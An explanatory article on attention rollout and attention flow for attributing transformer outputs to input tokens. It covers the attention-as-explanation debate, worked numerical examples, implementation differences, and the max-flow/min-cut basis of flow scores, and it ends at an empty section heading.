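# Attention rollout and attention flow: how they explain transformer outputs, what they cost and when they can be trusted

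## Why one layer's attention weights do not show which inputs mattered

Attention rollout and attention flow estimate how much each token, or piece, of an input contributed to the output of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models and many image classifiers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced both methods. Each of a transformer's stacked layers computes a table of attention weights, which set how much each position in the input takes from every other position. Above the first layer, these weights apply to vectors that earlier layers have already blended, so one layer's table does not show which input tokens mattered, although researchers had often treated it as an explanation of what the model did. Rollout and flow combine the tables of all layers into one score per input token.

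### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words in text and small patches of the picture in an image model. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the 2017 design) for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. Each layer then turns the n vectors it receives, one per position, into n new ones.

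A layer has two sublayers. In the first, self-attention, the model multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key at every position j and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A softmax function then turns the results into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to 1 over j. Position i receives the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. For n positions, the weights form an n×n attention matrix, in which row i shows how much position i draws from each position.

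Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer. The layer concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. A layer with H heads therefore has H attention matrices, and getting a single matrix for the layer requires merging them, usually by averaging.

The layer also adds its input, unchanged, to the output of the attention sublayer. Because of this residual connection, each position carries forward what it already held, whatever its attention weights are. The second sublayer, a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately and has its own residual connection. Information therefore moves between positions only through attention, which is the best reason to expect attention weights to be informative.

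A transformer can have an encoder, a decoder or both. In an encoder, every position may attend to every other. In a decoder, which produces text one token at a time, a causal mask restricts each position to itself and earlier ones. Vaswani and colleagues used both. BERT, a language model that appears in much of the research on attention, has only an encoder, while the GPT models have only a decoder. Encoders for classification often have an extra token, called CLS, that doesn't represent any word or image patch. The classifier receives only the final vector at that position, so finding which inputs mattered to the classification means finding where the contents of the CLS vector came from.

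### Why people want a score per token

An attribution gives each token a score that estimates how important the token was to the model's prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several ways to get one. A researcher can delete or mask a token and measure how the output changes, or compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to small changes in the token's vector. Other methods fit a simpler model around a single input, or average a token's contribution over many subsets of the tokens. Attention weights require the least extra computation because the model already computes them.

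Explanations are useful, according to Sun, because they can expose errors, failure modes and biased behaviour, and help users decide whether to rely on an output. A developer with a misclassified sentence wants to know which words led to the error. For images, the scores are displayed as a heat map over the picture. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout in this way to estimate how much each patch contributed to the CLS token of a vision transformer. An engineer can then check whether the bright region lies on the defect or on the background.

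A heat map can look sensible and still misrepresent the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because highlighted punctuation would signal a wrong answer, but the highlights would not show how the model reached any of its answers. For a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending, they argue, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Because any explanation simplifies, they also argue for assessing how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, rather than treating faithfulness as all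 or nothing.

### What attention refers to above the first layer

In layer 1, the input vector at each position comes from a single token, so a weight on position 4 is a weight on token 4. Layer 1 then mixes information across positions. By layer 2, the vector at position 4 contains information from every token that position 4 drew on, so a weight on position 4 is a weight on that mixture. Each later layer mixes the vectors further. Plots of attention usually label positions with the original words at every layer, which makes it easy to misread a weight on a position as a weight on the word shown there.

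Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much a 12-layer BERT model mixes information between tokens. For each vector inside the model, they computed the size of its gradient with respect to each input token and scaled these sizes to sum to 100%. The median share for a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is still about six times an even share. The position's own token usually remained the largest contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

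These shares measure sensitivity to small changes, which is not quite the same as content. Brunner and colleagues also recovered the original token from 93% of the last-layer vectors, using a learned linear map and a nearest-neighbour search. A vector therefore usually keeps a recognisable trace of the token it started from, but it can't stand in for that token, because most of what shaped it came from elsewhere.

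In a blog post about the 2020 paper, Abnar gives an example of how this affects an explanation. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural from the words before it, and it was right 96% of the time. One input was "The key to the cabinets", followed by a placeholder for the verb. The verb should be singular to agree with "key", and the plural "cabinets" is a distraction.

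In the last layer, the CLS token's attention is almost uniform over all positions, so someone who looked only there would conclude that every word mattered about equally. In layer 3, the CLS token attends mostly to the verb position, but looking only at that layer would also mislead, because that position holds no word. In layer 1, the verb position attends mostly to "key". Only layers 1 and 3 together suggest that information passes from "key" to the verb position and then to CLS.

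Abnar and Zuidema suggest that the weights are flat in the higher layers because the vectors there have absorbed so much context that they may all carry similar information. If so, it makes little difference which of them CLS draws on, and the last layer's weights cannot distinguish the tokens. The example is weak evidence by itself, because it is a single well-chosen sentence and the route through "key" is the one that a reader who knows grammar would hope to find. But in most layers of this model, raw attention (the weights of a single layer, used as they are) also agreed poorly with the effect of blanking out words.

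### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers began to argue over whether attention explains anything even in models simpler than transformers, mostly recurrent networks (which process words in sequence) with an attention layer on top. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, and that shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. For one negative film review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and got essentially the same output. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers. In 84 to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset, the decision stayed the same whether they zeroed the highest weight or a random one. When they zeroed weights one after another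 until the decision changed, ranking by gradient often took fewer steps than ranking by attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the shuffling. They argued that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in weights it would never produce reveals little about the model. Attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and finding a second one does not make the first false. They also showed that on some of the datasets a model with fixed uniform weights did about as well as one with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on a news task, where 1 is perfect), which makes those datasets a poor test of attention. They then managed to train whole models that imitated the original predictions with different attention, though these adversarial weights moved less far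 than Jain and Wallace's had. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that processed words one at a time. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform ones and 0.700 with the adversarial ones, so the learned weights had captured something real about which words matter. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that the existence of such alternatives should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation.

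Mixing explains part of the disagreement. On film reviews, Jain and Wallace found a correlation of 0.37 between attention weights and gradients for the recurrent network, but about 0.65 when the encoder handled each word separately, so that nothing had mixed before the attention layer. Serrano and Smith also found that without a mixing encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. A transformer resembles the recurrent network in this respect, because every layer above the first attends to mixtures.

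With long inputs, a head's attention weights are also not unique in general. Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens once the number of tokens exceeds the length of the head's value vectors (64 in BERT) by more than one. Infinitely many other sets of positive weights, with each row still summing to 1, would then give exactly the same output. There are more value vectors than entries in each vector, so the vectors cannot all be linearly independent, and some changes to the weights cancel out.

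Researchers still disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the debate in *Is Attention Explanation?* and found that the answer depends on the task and on what people mean by explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful token scores should prefer attention to methods designed to produce them. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied decoder language models. They increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24% at short range, but saw no overall improvement in any of four models. They concluded that these tokens help because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. This is a reason for caution about any method that uses only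 attention weights, including rollout and flow.

### The attention graph

Abnar and Zuidema wanted a better diagnostic tool for visualisation and debugging, a narrower aim than settling this dispute. Their approach takes the attention weights as given and corrects for the mixing. It starts from an attention graph, which has one node for each position at each layer, plus a bottom row for the input tokens. Edges run down from each node to all the nodes one layer below, and the weight of an edge is the matching entry of the attention matrix, averaged over the heads. Abnar and Zuidema then add weight to the edge that leads straight down to the same position, to represent the residual connection, which carries each position's contents directly to the next layer.

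In this graph, the "key" example is a path from CLS in the top row down to the verb position, and from there to "key" at the bottom. If each word is one token, the input has seven positions, counting CLS and the placeholder. Five intermediate rows of seven nodes each lie between the top node and any given input token, so there are 7⁵ or 16,807 paths between them. That is too many to follow by eye, and a score for "key" has to account for every path that ends there.

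Later researchers still trace routes, but through different graphs. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes two such methods. Information flow routes uses a graph that includes the model's internal components as well as its token positions, and FlowTracer gives the edges capacities and reweights those edges according to how well they reach the output under study. In the 2020 paper, rollout and flow share a simple graph but interpret its edge weights differently. Rollout treats a weight as the proportion of information that passes along the edge, so weights multiply along a path, while flow treats it as a capacity, the most that the edge can carry.

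## How attention rollout is computed

Rollout produces an n×n matrix R for the whole model. Row i estimates how much of the final vector at position i came from each input token. Rollout computes R by averaging the heads' attention matrices in each layer, adjusting each average for the residual connection and multiplying the resulting matrices together. The row of R for the output position is the attribution.

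### From attention weights to token scores

The program runs the model once on the input and stores the attention matrix of every head. For each layer l, it averages the matrices of its H heads entry by entry into one matrix, W(l), whose rows still sum to 1.

This average leaves out the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema write the combined step as V + WV = (W + I)V, where V holds the vectors that enter the layer and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of W + I sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them:

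A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Half of each position's new content now comes directly from the same position, and the other half is divided according to the attention weights. For example, a position that gives itself an attention weight of 0.2 has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 on the edge to itself. The feed-forward sublayer gets no matrix because it moves no information between positions.

The program then multiplies the adjusted matrices, with the top layer on the left and layer 1, which acts on the input first, on the right:

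R = A(L) · A(L−1) · … · A(1)

The order of multiplication matters, because swapping two matrices generally changes their product. Each partial product gives the scores for the vectors that leave one layer. A(1) gives them for layer 1, A(2) · A(1) for layer 2, and so on.

The row to read depends on how the model produces its output. A classifier with a CLS token uses the CLS row. Abnar and Zuidema read the row of the masked position to see how BERT chose between "his" and "her" for a masked pronoun. Some models have no CLS token and average all their final vectors. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, study models of this kind that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, with one token per measurement. They average R over the dataset and add up each column. This ranks the measurements in the same order as the average row would,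 because a column's sum is n times its mean.

### Why the matrix product adds up every path

For two layers, the definition of matrix multiplication gives

Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ A(2)ᵢₖ · A(1)ₖⱼ

Each term in the sum corresponds to one path through the attention graph, from position i at the top, through position k in the middle, to token j at the bottom. If 30% of position i's content comes from position k, and 40% of position k's content comes from token j, then 12% of position i's content comes from token j by that path. Adding the terms for every k covers every path from i to j. Each further matrix makes the paths one edge longer. In the "key" example, with six layers and seven positions, five matrix multiplications add up all 16,807 paths between CLS and each token.

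The rows of R also sum to 1. Row i of A(2) · A(1) is an average of the rows of A(1), weighted by the entries in row i of A(2), which sum to 1. Each row of A(1) sums to 1, so their weighted average does too, and the same holds at every later layer. Rollout scores are therefore shares of a whole and never negative.

*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) describes R as the transition matrix of a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. A walker starts at an output position and moves down one layer at a time, choosing its next position with a probability equal to the edge weight. Rᵢⱼ is the probability that a walker starting at position i ends on token j. At every layer, the walker has a 50% chance of taking the residual connection and staying in place, regardless of the attention weights. In a 12-layer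 model, it follows attention in six layers on average and has a 1 in 4,096 chance of taking only residual connections. These figures follow from the formula and would be the same for any 12-layer model, trained or not.

### A three-token example

Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens, and its output comes from position 1. After the residual step, the rows of the layer 1 matrix are (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). In layer 2, position 1 has raw attention (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so token 3 would seem most important from that layer alone. The residual step changes this row to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Each cell below shows the weight of one path, and the last row shows the total for each token.

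| Path from position 1 | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through position 1 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.6 × 0 = 0 |
| Through position 2 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Through position 3 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Rollout score | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Token 3 ranks first in raw attention but last in the rollout, because the residual step halves the weight on position 3 from 0.6 to 0.3, and 40% of position 3's content now comes from token 2. Token 2 ranks first, even though position 1 draws only 0.1 from position 2, because positions 1 and 3 both picked up some of token 2 in layer 1.

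### What the calculation assumes

Rollout's arithmetic is exact, but it describes a much simpler model than the real one. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) calls rollout a simplification that keeps the attention process, represents residual connections with identity matrices and ignores everything else. The real model does use its attention matrices to move information, but *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* points out that it never averages its heads or multiplies the matrices of different layers together.

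Rollout assumes that token identities combine linearly, in proportions set by the attention weights. In a real layer, each head first multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, which can shrink one vector and enlarge another. A vector that shrinks to almost nothing contributes little to the output even if its attention weight is large, but rollout counts that weight in full. Contributions can also cancel each other out. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) object in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout doesn't separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it, so a token can score highly when its contributions should have cancelled out.

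Averaging counts all heads equally, even if some affect the output more than others. If one of eight heads gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the other seven give it zero, the average is about 0.11, and the residual step reduces that to about 0.06. If the layer's output depends mainly on that one head, rollout badly underestimates the token's influence.

Rollout also assumes that the residual connection carries exactly half of the content. That figure comes from giving W and I equal coefficients, not from measuring how large the two contributions are. Rola writes the step more generally as A = (1 − α)I + αW, where rollout sets α to ½ and a value of 1 removes the residual connection altogether. Rola also notes that the vision model DINOv2 scales each branch by learned multipliers, so its residual share isn't literally a half. The choice can decide the result. Applying other shares to the same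 raw attention weights as in the example gives these scores:

| Residual share in each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 (rollout) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Token 1 moves from last place to second, then to first. A rollout ranking is therefore only as reliable as the assumed share, at least when scores are as close as 0.38 and 0.42.

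### Scores for a single head

Averaging hides what individual heads do, so researchers sometimes want a rollout for one head. Multiplying the attention matrices of same-numbered heads, such as head 3 in every layer, gives a result that depends on how the heads are numbered, which is arbitrary. Reordering the heads of one layer, along with the matching parts of its output matrix, changes the products but not the model's behaviour. This method also treats each head as a separate channel through the model, although every layer merges the outputs of its heads before passing them on.

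Abnar and Zuidema avoid this by separating the heads only in the layer under study. They multiply head k's matrix in that layer by the ordinary rollout of the layers below, which merges their heads. The result estimates which input tokens head k draws on, given how all the heads in the lower layers have mixed information across tokens.

*EEGChaT* (2025) keeps the heads separate throughout and computes one rollout per head. Its model selects useful channels from electrodes implanted in the brain, and it uses the rollouts to determine how much weight to give each channel. The separate matrices preserve differences between heads that averaging would blur, but reading each matrix as the work of a single head assumes that heads don't mix between layers.

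### Variants in software

Programs that offer rollout differ in details, some of which are harmless. For example, Chefer and colleagues define rollout with I + W and never halve it. As long as each row of W sums to 1, I + W is exactly 2A, so the product over L layers is 2ᴸ times the usual one. The scores in the example become 1.52, 1.68 and 0.80, which no longer sum to 1 but have the same ranking and proportions. A heat map that scales its brightest patch to 1 would look identical.

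Other ways of merging the heads have a larger effect. The maximum keeps a connection if any head gives it a high weight, while the minimum keeps it only if every head does. The clinical library PyHealth accepts only the mean. The osc code also offers the maximum or a function of the user's choice, and an attention visualiser on Hugging Face offers the mean, maximum or minimum.

Combining heads by their maximum or minimum instead of their mean also changes the strength of the residual connection. Suppose that two heads give a pair of tokens the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The mean is (0.5, 0.5), the maximum (0.9, 0.9) and the minimum (0.1, 0.1). Adding the identity matrix and rescaling the row to sum to 1 then gives the residual connection a share of 50% with the mean, 36% with the maximum and 83% with the minimum. Maps made with different methods may therefore differ because of the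 residual share and not because of the heads.

The Hugging Face visualiser also discards the lowest weights in each layer, 90% of them by default. An image model that cuts a picture into 14 × 14 patches and adds a CLS token has 197 positions, so each layer has 38,809 weights. The default setting keeps about 3,900 of these, or 20 per position on average. Because the program ranks all the weights in a layer together, some positions can keep many weights while others keep none. A position that loses all its weights has only its residual connection left, so rollout treats it as if it had copied its old vector unchanged.

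In the three-token example, discarding the two weights of 0.2 in layer 2 and rescaling changes the row from (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) to (0.625, 0, 0.375). The scores become 0.375, 0.40 and 0.225. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the first two tokens shrinks from 0.04 to 0.025.

The visualiser's code rescales incorrectly, dividing column j by the sum of row j instead of dividing each row by its own sum. When heads are averaged and no weights are discarded, every row already sums to 1 and the error has no effect. At the default setting the row sums differ, so the rescaled rows no longer sum to 1 and the scores are no longer shares. The code for image models by Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, does divide each row by its own sum. Two programs can therefore produce different "rollout" maps from the same model and picture, and a published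 map is hard to interpret unless its makers state how they merged heads, discarded weights and rescaled.

### No gradients and no target class

Rollout needs one forward pass of the model and, unlike gradient methods, no backward pass. It also needs the attention matrices. Fast implementations of attention often avoid storing these, so the Hugging Face visualiser switches to a slower implementation.

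Nothing in the formula refers to an output class, so rollout is class-agnostic. For a picture of a cat and a dog, it gives the same heat map for "cat" and "dog". PyHealth's function accepts a target class for compatibility with the library's other methods, but ignores it. Rollout can suggest which parts of the input reached the output position, but it can't show which of them supported one answer over another. Methods that weight attention by gradients add that distinction.

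Although rollout doesn't use gradients, every step of it is differentiable, so a training process can pass gradients through it. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) does this to bring a vision transformer's attention closer to human attention. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss computed from the rollout map. Because the model has been trained on this loss, the map is no longer an independent check on the model.

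### Where people use it

Rollout began as a method for language models and then spread to vision (Karim and Wildes, 2023, *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*). The creators of the original vision transformer used it to show which parts of a picture their model drew on. For vision transformers, a program typically takes the CLS row, drops the entry for CLS itself, arranges the remaining scores in a grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. Gosthipaty and Paul compared such maps across several models and judged the best to be those of DeiT, a vision transformer trained with more regularisation. They compared the maps by eye, which doesn't show that DeiT's are more faithful.

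Medical researchers use the same kind of map. In *Artificial intelligence-integrated multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, two senior retinal specialists reviewed the maps and found them clinically plausible for correctly classified cases. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful. The bright regions differed between diseases, but so did the images. For any single image, rollout would have produced the same map whichever disease the user chose.

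The formula has to change when a layer's attention matrix isn't square, because an identity matrix can't be added to it. *Efficient WSI classification with sequence reduction and transformers pretrained on text* describes such a model for whole-slide images, which are scans of tissue so large that the first layer condenses their many patches into a shorter sequence. That layer has fewer outputs than inputs, so its attention matrix is rectangular. The researchers added a row of zeros to this matrix and used it as the first layer's factor in the product, and they could still trace the classification back to individual patches.

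In health records, the tokens can be diagnoses, procedures or drugs. PyHealth uses rollout to score each code in a patient's record. When a model first merges the codes of each visit into one vector, rollout can score only the visit as a whole. PyHealth then copies that score to every code in the visit, so a routine code gets the same score as a decisive one. PyHealth recommends rollout for finding out which codes drove a prediction. Biccari and colleagues interpret the scores more cautiously for their age-prediction models. They treat them as a description of how attention spreads information between measurements, and warn against taking them as causal effects or as a faithful attribution of the whole model.

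## How attention flow is computed

Attention flow uses the same residual-adjusted matrices as rollout but treats each weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. A token's score is the most that the whole network could carry between that token and the output position. Computing this score means solving a maximum-flow problem, a standard problem in the study of networks.

### Maximum flow and minimum cut

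*Maximal Flow Through a Network* (Ford and Fulkerson, 1956) describes two cities connected by rail through other cities. Each link has a capacity, and the task is to find the largest steady flow from one city to the other. Ford and Fulkerson took the problem from T. E. Harris, who had studied the railways between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe with a retired general, Frank Ross. According to the textbook chapter *Maximum Flows & Minimum Cuts*, Harris and Ross modelled the railways as 44 regions joined by 105 links, and worked out how much the network could carry and the cheapest way to disrupt it.

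A flow network consists of nodes joined by one-way edges. One node is the source, where the flow starts, and another is the sink, where it ends. The capacity of an edge is the most it can carry, such as 20 trains a day on a stretch of track. A flow assigns each edge an amount no greater than its capacity. It must also obey conservation, which means every node except the source and the sink passes on exactly what it receives. If 12 trains a day arrive at a junction, 12 must leave. The value of the flow is the total that leaves the source, and a maximum flow is one with the largest possible value.

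A cut divides the nodes into two groups, with the source in one and the sink in the other. Its capacity is the total capacity of the edges that lead from the source's group to the sink's. Everything that reaches the sink has to cross the cut, so no flow can be larger than the capacity of any cut. For example, if trains can enter a city only over two bridges, which can carry 5 and 8 trains a day, the city can't receive more than 13 trains a day. Ford and Fulkerson proved that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut, which is the cut with the smallest capacity. You can therefore prove that a flow is a maximum by finding a cut whose capacity equals it.

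### Building the network for an encoder

Abnar and Zuidema turn the attention graph into a flow network by using its weights as capacities. An edge from position i in one layer to position j in the layer below has capacity Aᵢⱼ, the same weight it has in rollout. The source is the output position in the top layer, such as CLS, and the sink is one input token. They compute the maximum flow between the two as that token's score, then repeat the calculation for each of the other input tokens.

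The network has n(L + 1) nodes and n²L edges. The "key" example has seven positions and six layers, so its network has 49 nodes and 294 edges. The algorithm works on these edges without listing the 16,807 paths between CLS and a token.

Some descriptions reverse the direction. In Abnar's blog post, the flow runs from the input token up to the output position, as information does in the model. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) also puts the source at the input, and it spells out the network that Abnar and Zuidema had described only briefly. For a classifier, it connects the sink only to the final vector of the classification token. The direction doesn't affect the scores, because reversing every edge and swapping source and sink leaves the maximum flow unchanged.

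Metzger and colleagues also build networks using only the weights of the same-numbered head in every layer. They report useful results and suggest that heads tend to keep their tasks from layer to layer, although the objections to multiplying same-numbered heads in rollout also apply here.

### How an algorithm finds the maximum

*Maximum Flows & Minimum Cuts* describes Ford and Fulkerson's augmenting-path algorithm. It starts with no flow and looks for any path from source to sink on which every edge has spare capacity. It sends as much flow along that path as the edge with the least spare capacity allows, updates the spare capacities and looks for another path.

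An early choice may block a better one, so the algorithm also needs a way to undo its choices. If an edge carries 0.3, the algorithm adds a reverse edge with a capacity of 0.3. Sending 0.1 along the reverse edge takes 0.1 off the original edge and routes it elsewhere. When no path from the source to the sink remains, even with reverse edges, the flow is a maximum. The nodes that the source can still reach form one side of a minimum cut.

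With whole-number capacities, every step adds at least 1 to the flow, so the algorithm must stop. Attention weights are decimals, and according to the chapter, rounding errors can make a carelessly written program loop forever. Always choosing a path with the fewest edges prevents this. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) also make a whole-number version of the capacities by multiplying the weights by a power of ten large enough to make the smallest positive weight at least 1, then dropping the decimals.

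### The three-token example again

In the two-layer example from the previous section, position 1 has weights (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) in layer 2. The rows of layer 1 are (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). A path can carry only as much flow as its smallest weight allows, so each cell below is the smaller of two weights, whereas rollout multiplied them.

| Path from position 1 | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
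|---|---|---|---|
| Through position 1 | min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6 | min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4 | min(0.6, 0) = 0 |
| Through position 2 | min(0.1, 0.2) = 0.1 | min(0.1, 0.6) = 0.1 | min(0.1, 0.2) = 0.1 |
| Through position 3 | min(0.3, 0) = 0 | min(0.3, 0.4) = 0.3 | min(0.3, 0.6) = 0.3 |
| Flow score | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The flows along the paths can be added here because each path to a given token goes through a different middle position, so no two share an edge. Removing the edges from the source to positions 2 and 3 (0.1 and 0.3) and the edge from position 1 to token 2 (0.4) separates the source from token 2. The capacities of this cut add up to 0.8, which confirms the result for token 2.

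The flow scores add up to 1.9, so they aren't proportions. Dividing them by 1.9 gives 0.37, 0.42 and 0.21, almost the same as the 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20 from rollout. Metzger and colleagues warn that flow values have no absolute meaning and can be compared only between tokens in the same layer of the same model.

However, the two methods respond differently when a weight changes. Suppose position 3 drew 0.3 from token 2 instead of 0.4, and 0.7 from token 3 instead of 0.6. Rollout would fall to 0.39 for token 2 and rise to 0.23 for token 3. The flow scores would stay the same, because the smallest capacity on a path limits its flow, and on both paths that is still the 0.3 on the edge from the source to position 3.

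### When paths share an edge

With three or more layers, paths to the same token can share edges, so adding up the minimum capacity of each path can count the same capacity twice. Suppose the model has a third layer, and the output now comes from position 1 of that layer, which has weights (0.7, 0.3, 0). In layer 2, position 2 has weights (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and the other weights are as before. S is the output, P1 and P2 are the positions after layer 2, and Q1, Q2 and Q3 are the positions after layer 1.

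Four paths lead from S to token 1:

| Path | Capacities | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| S → P1 → Q1 → token 1 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| S → P1 → Q2 → token 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 |
| S → P2 → Q1 → token 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| S → P2 → Q2 → token 1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2 |

The minima add up to 1.2, but the edges out of S can carry only 1 in total. The two paths through Q1 have minima of 0.6 and 0.3, but both end on the edge from Q1 to token 1, which can carry at most 0.6. The two paths through Q2 also share an edge, with a capacity of 0.2. The maximum flow is therefore at most 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

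The algorithm reaches 0.8 even if it starts with a poor choice:

| Step | Path | Amount sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → P2 → Q1 → token 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | S → P1 → Q1 → token 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | S → P1 → Q2 → token 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | S → P1 → Q1 → P2 → Q2 → token 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

After step 3, no ordinary path has any capacity left. Step 4 runs backwards along the edge from P2 to Q1, so P2 now sends 0.1 of its flow to Q2 instead of Q1. This makes room at Q1 for another 0.1 from P1. Both edges into token 1 are now full, so the flow cannot increase any further.

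The same calculation gives 1.0 for token 2 and 0.6 for token 3. Rollout gives the three tokens 0.36, 0.45 and 0.19. Adding the third layer raises the ratio of the highest score to the lowest from 2.1 to 2.3 for rollout, but lowers it from 2.0 to 1.7 for flow.

### Limits on a score

The minimum-cut theorem implies an upper limit on flow scores. Abnar and Zuidema do not state this limit, but deriving it requires only two cuts.

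One cut separates the output position from everything below it. The edges it crosses form a row of an attention matrix, so their capacities add up to 1. The other cut separates the token from everything above it. The edges it crosses form the token's column in the layer 1 matrix. A flow can't exceed either cut, so for token j,

score ≤ min(1, Σₖ A(1)ₖⱼ)

The column sum is 0.5 from the residual connection plus half the raw attention that the token receives from all positions in layer 1. Column sums average 1 because each of the matrix's n rows sums to 1. A column sum can't fall below 0.5, even for a token that no position attends to. In the example, the column sums are 0.8, 1.4 and 0.8, so the upper limits are 0.8, 1 and 0.8. With three layers, tokens 1 and 2 have reached their limits.

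A token's rollout score is a lower limit on its flow score. Rollout sends a total of 1 down from the output and divides it at each position according to the weights. The amount on any edge is the edge's weight times the amount that reached the position above it. Since at most 1 can reach that position, the amount on the edge never exceeds the edge's weight. The part that ends at token j is therefore a valid flow to token j, and the maximum flow must be at least as large. A token's flow score always lies between its rollout score and the upper limit.

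This fits Abnar and Zuidema's description of rollout as the stricter of the two methods.

### Why deep networks can flatten the scores

Each extra layer gives the flow more routes around a low-capacity edge, but it doesn't raise the upper limit on the flow. Uniform attention shows how quickly differences between token scores can disappear. If there are 50 tokens and every position attends equally to all of them, each position has a weight of 0.51 on itself and 0.01 on every other position after the residual step. The table compares the scores for the output position's own token with those for any other token.

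| Layers | Rollout, own token | Rollout, other token | Flow, own token | Flow, other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.015 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1425 | 0.0175 | 1 | 0.99 |

After three layers, rollout still scores the position's own token about eight times as high as any other, while flow gives all the tokens almost the same score. Each edge to another position has a small capacity, but together the 50 routes can carry nearly all the flow that leaves the source.

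If the flow to every token reaches its upper limit, all the scores lie between 0.5 and 1, so no token can score more than twice as high as another. Every token that received at least average attention in layer 1 scores exactly 1, which leaves ties at the top of the ranking, where most users look first. The weights above layer 1 no longer affect the scores, and every output position gives the same result. Depth alone doesn't guarantee that flows reach the limit, since no flow would reach any other token if every position attended only to itself. But the near-uniform attention in the upper layers of Abnar and Zuidema's model is the kind that gives flow indirect routes to each token.

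Abnar and Zuidema observed that flow weights are "amortized among the set of most attended tokens", so flow can highlight a group of important tokens without distinguishing sharply between them. In one of their sentences, "article" is the subject of the missing verb and "systems" is a distractor. The model answered correctly, and both methods gave relatively high weights to both words. Abnar and Zuidema thought rollout's sharper focus was sensible for a sentence that the model got wrong, but less so for this one. They consider flow's looser treatment of the weights useful because both methods rest on many simplifying assumptions.

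Because each token's score has an upper limit, two tokens may have similar scores either because they mattered about equally or because both reached their limits. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Users can check with little computation by summing the columns of the layer 1 matrix to get the limits, then counting how many scores equal them. If most do, the scores provide little information about what happened in the rest of the model.

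### One flow per token or one flow for all

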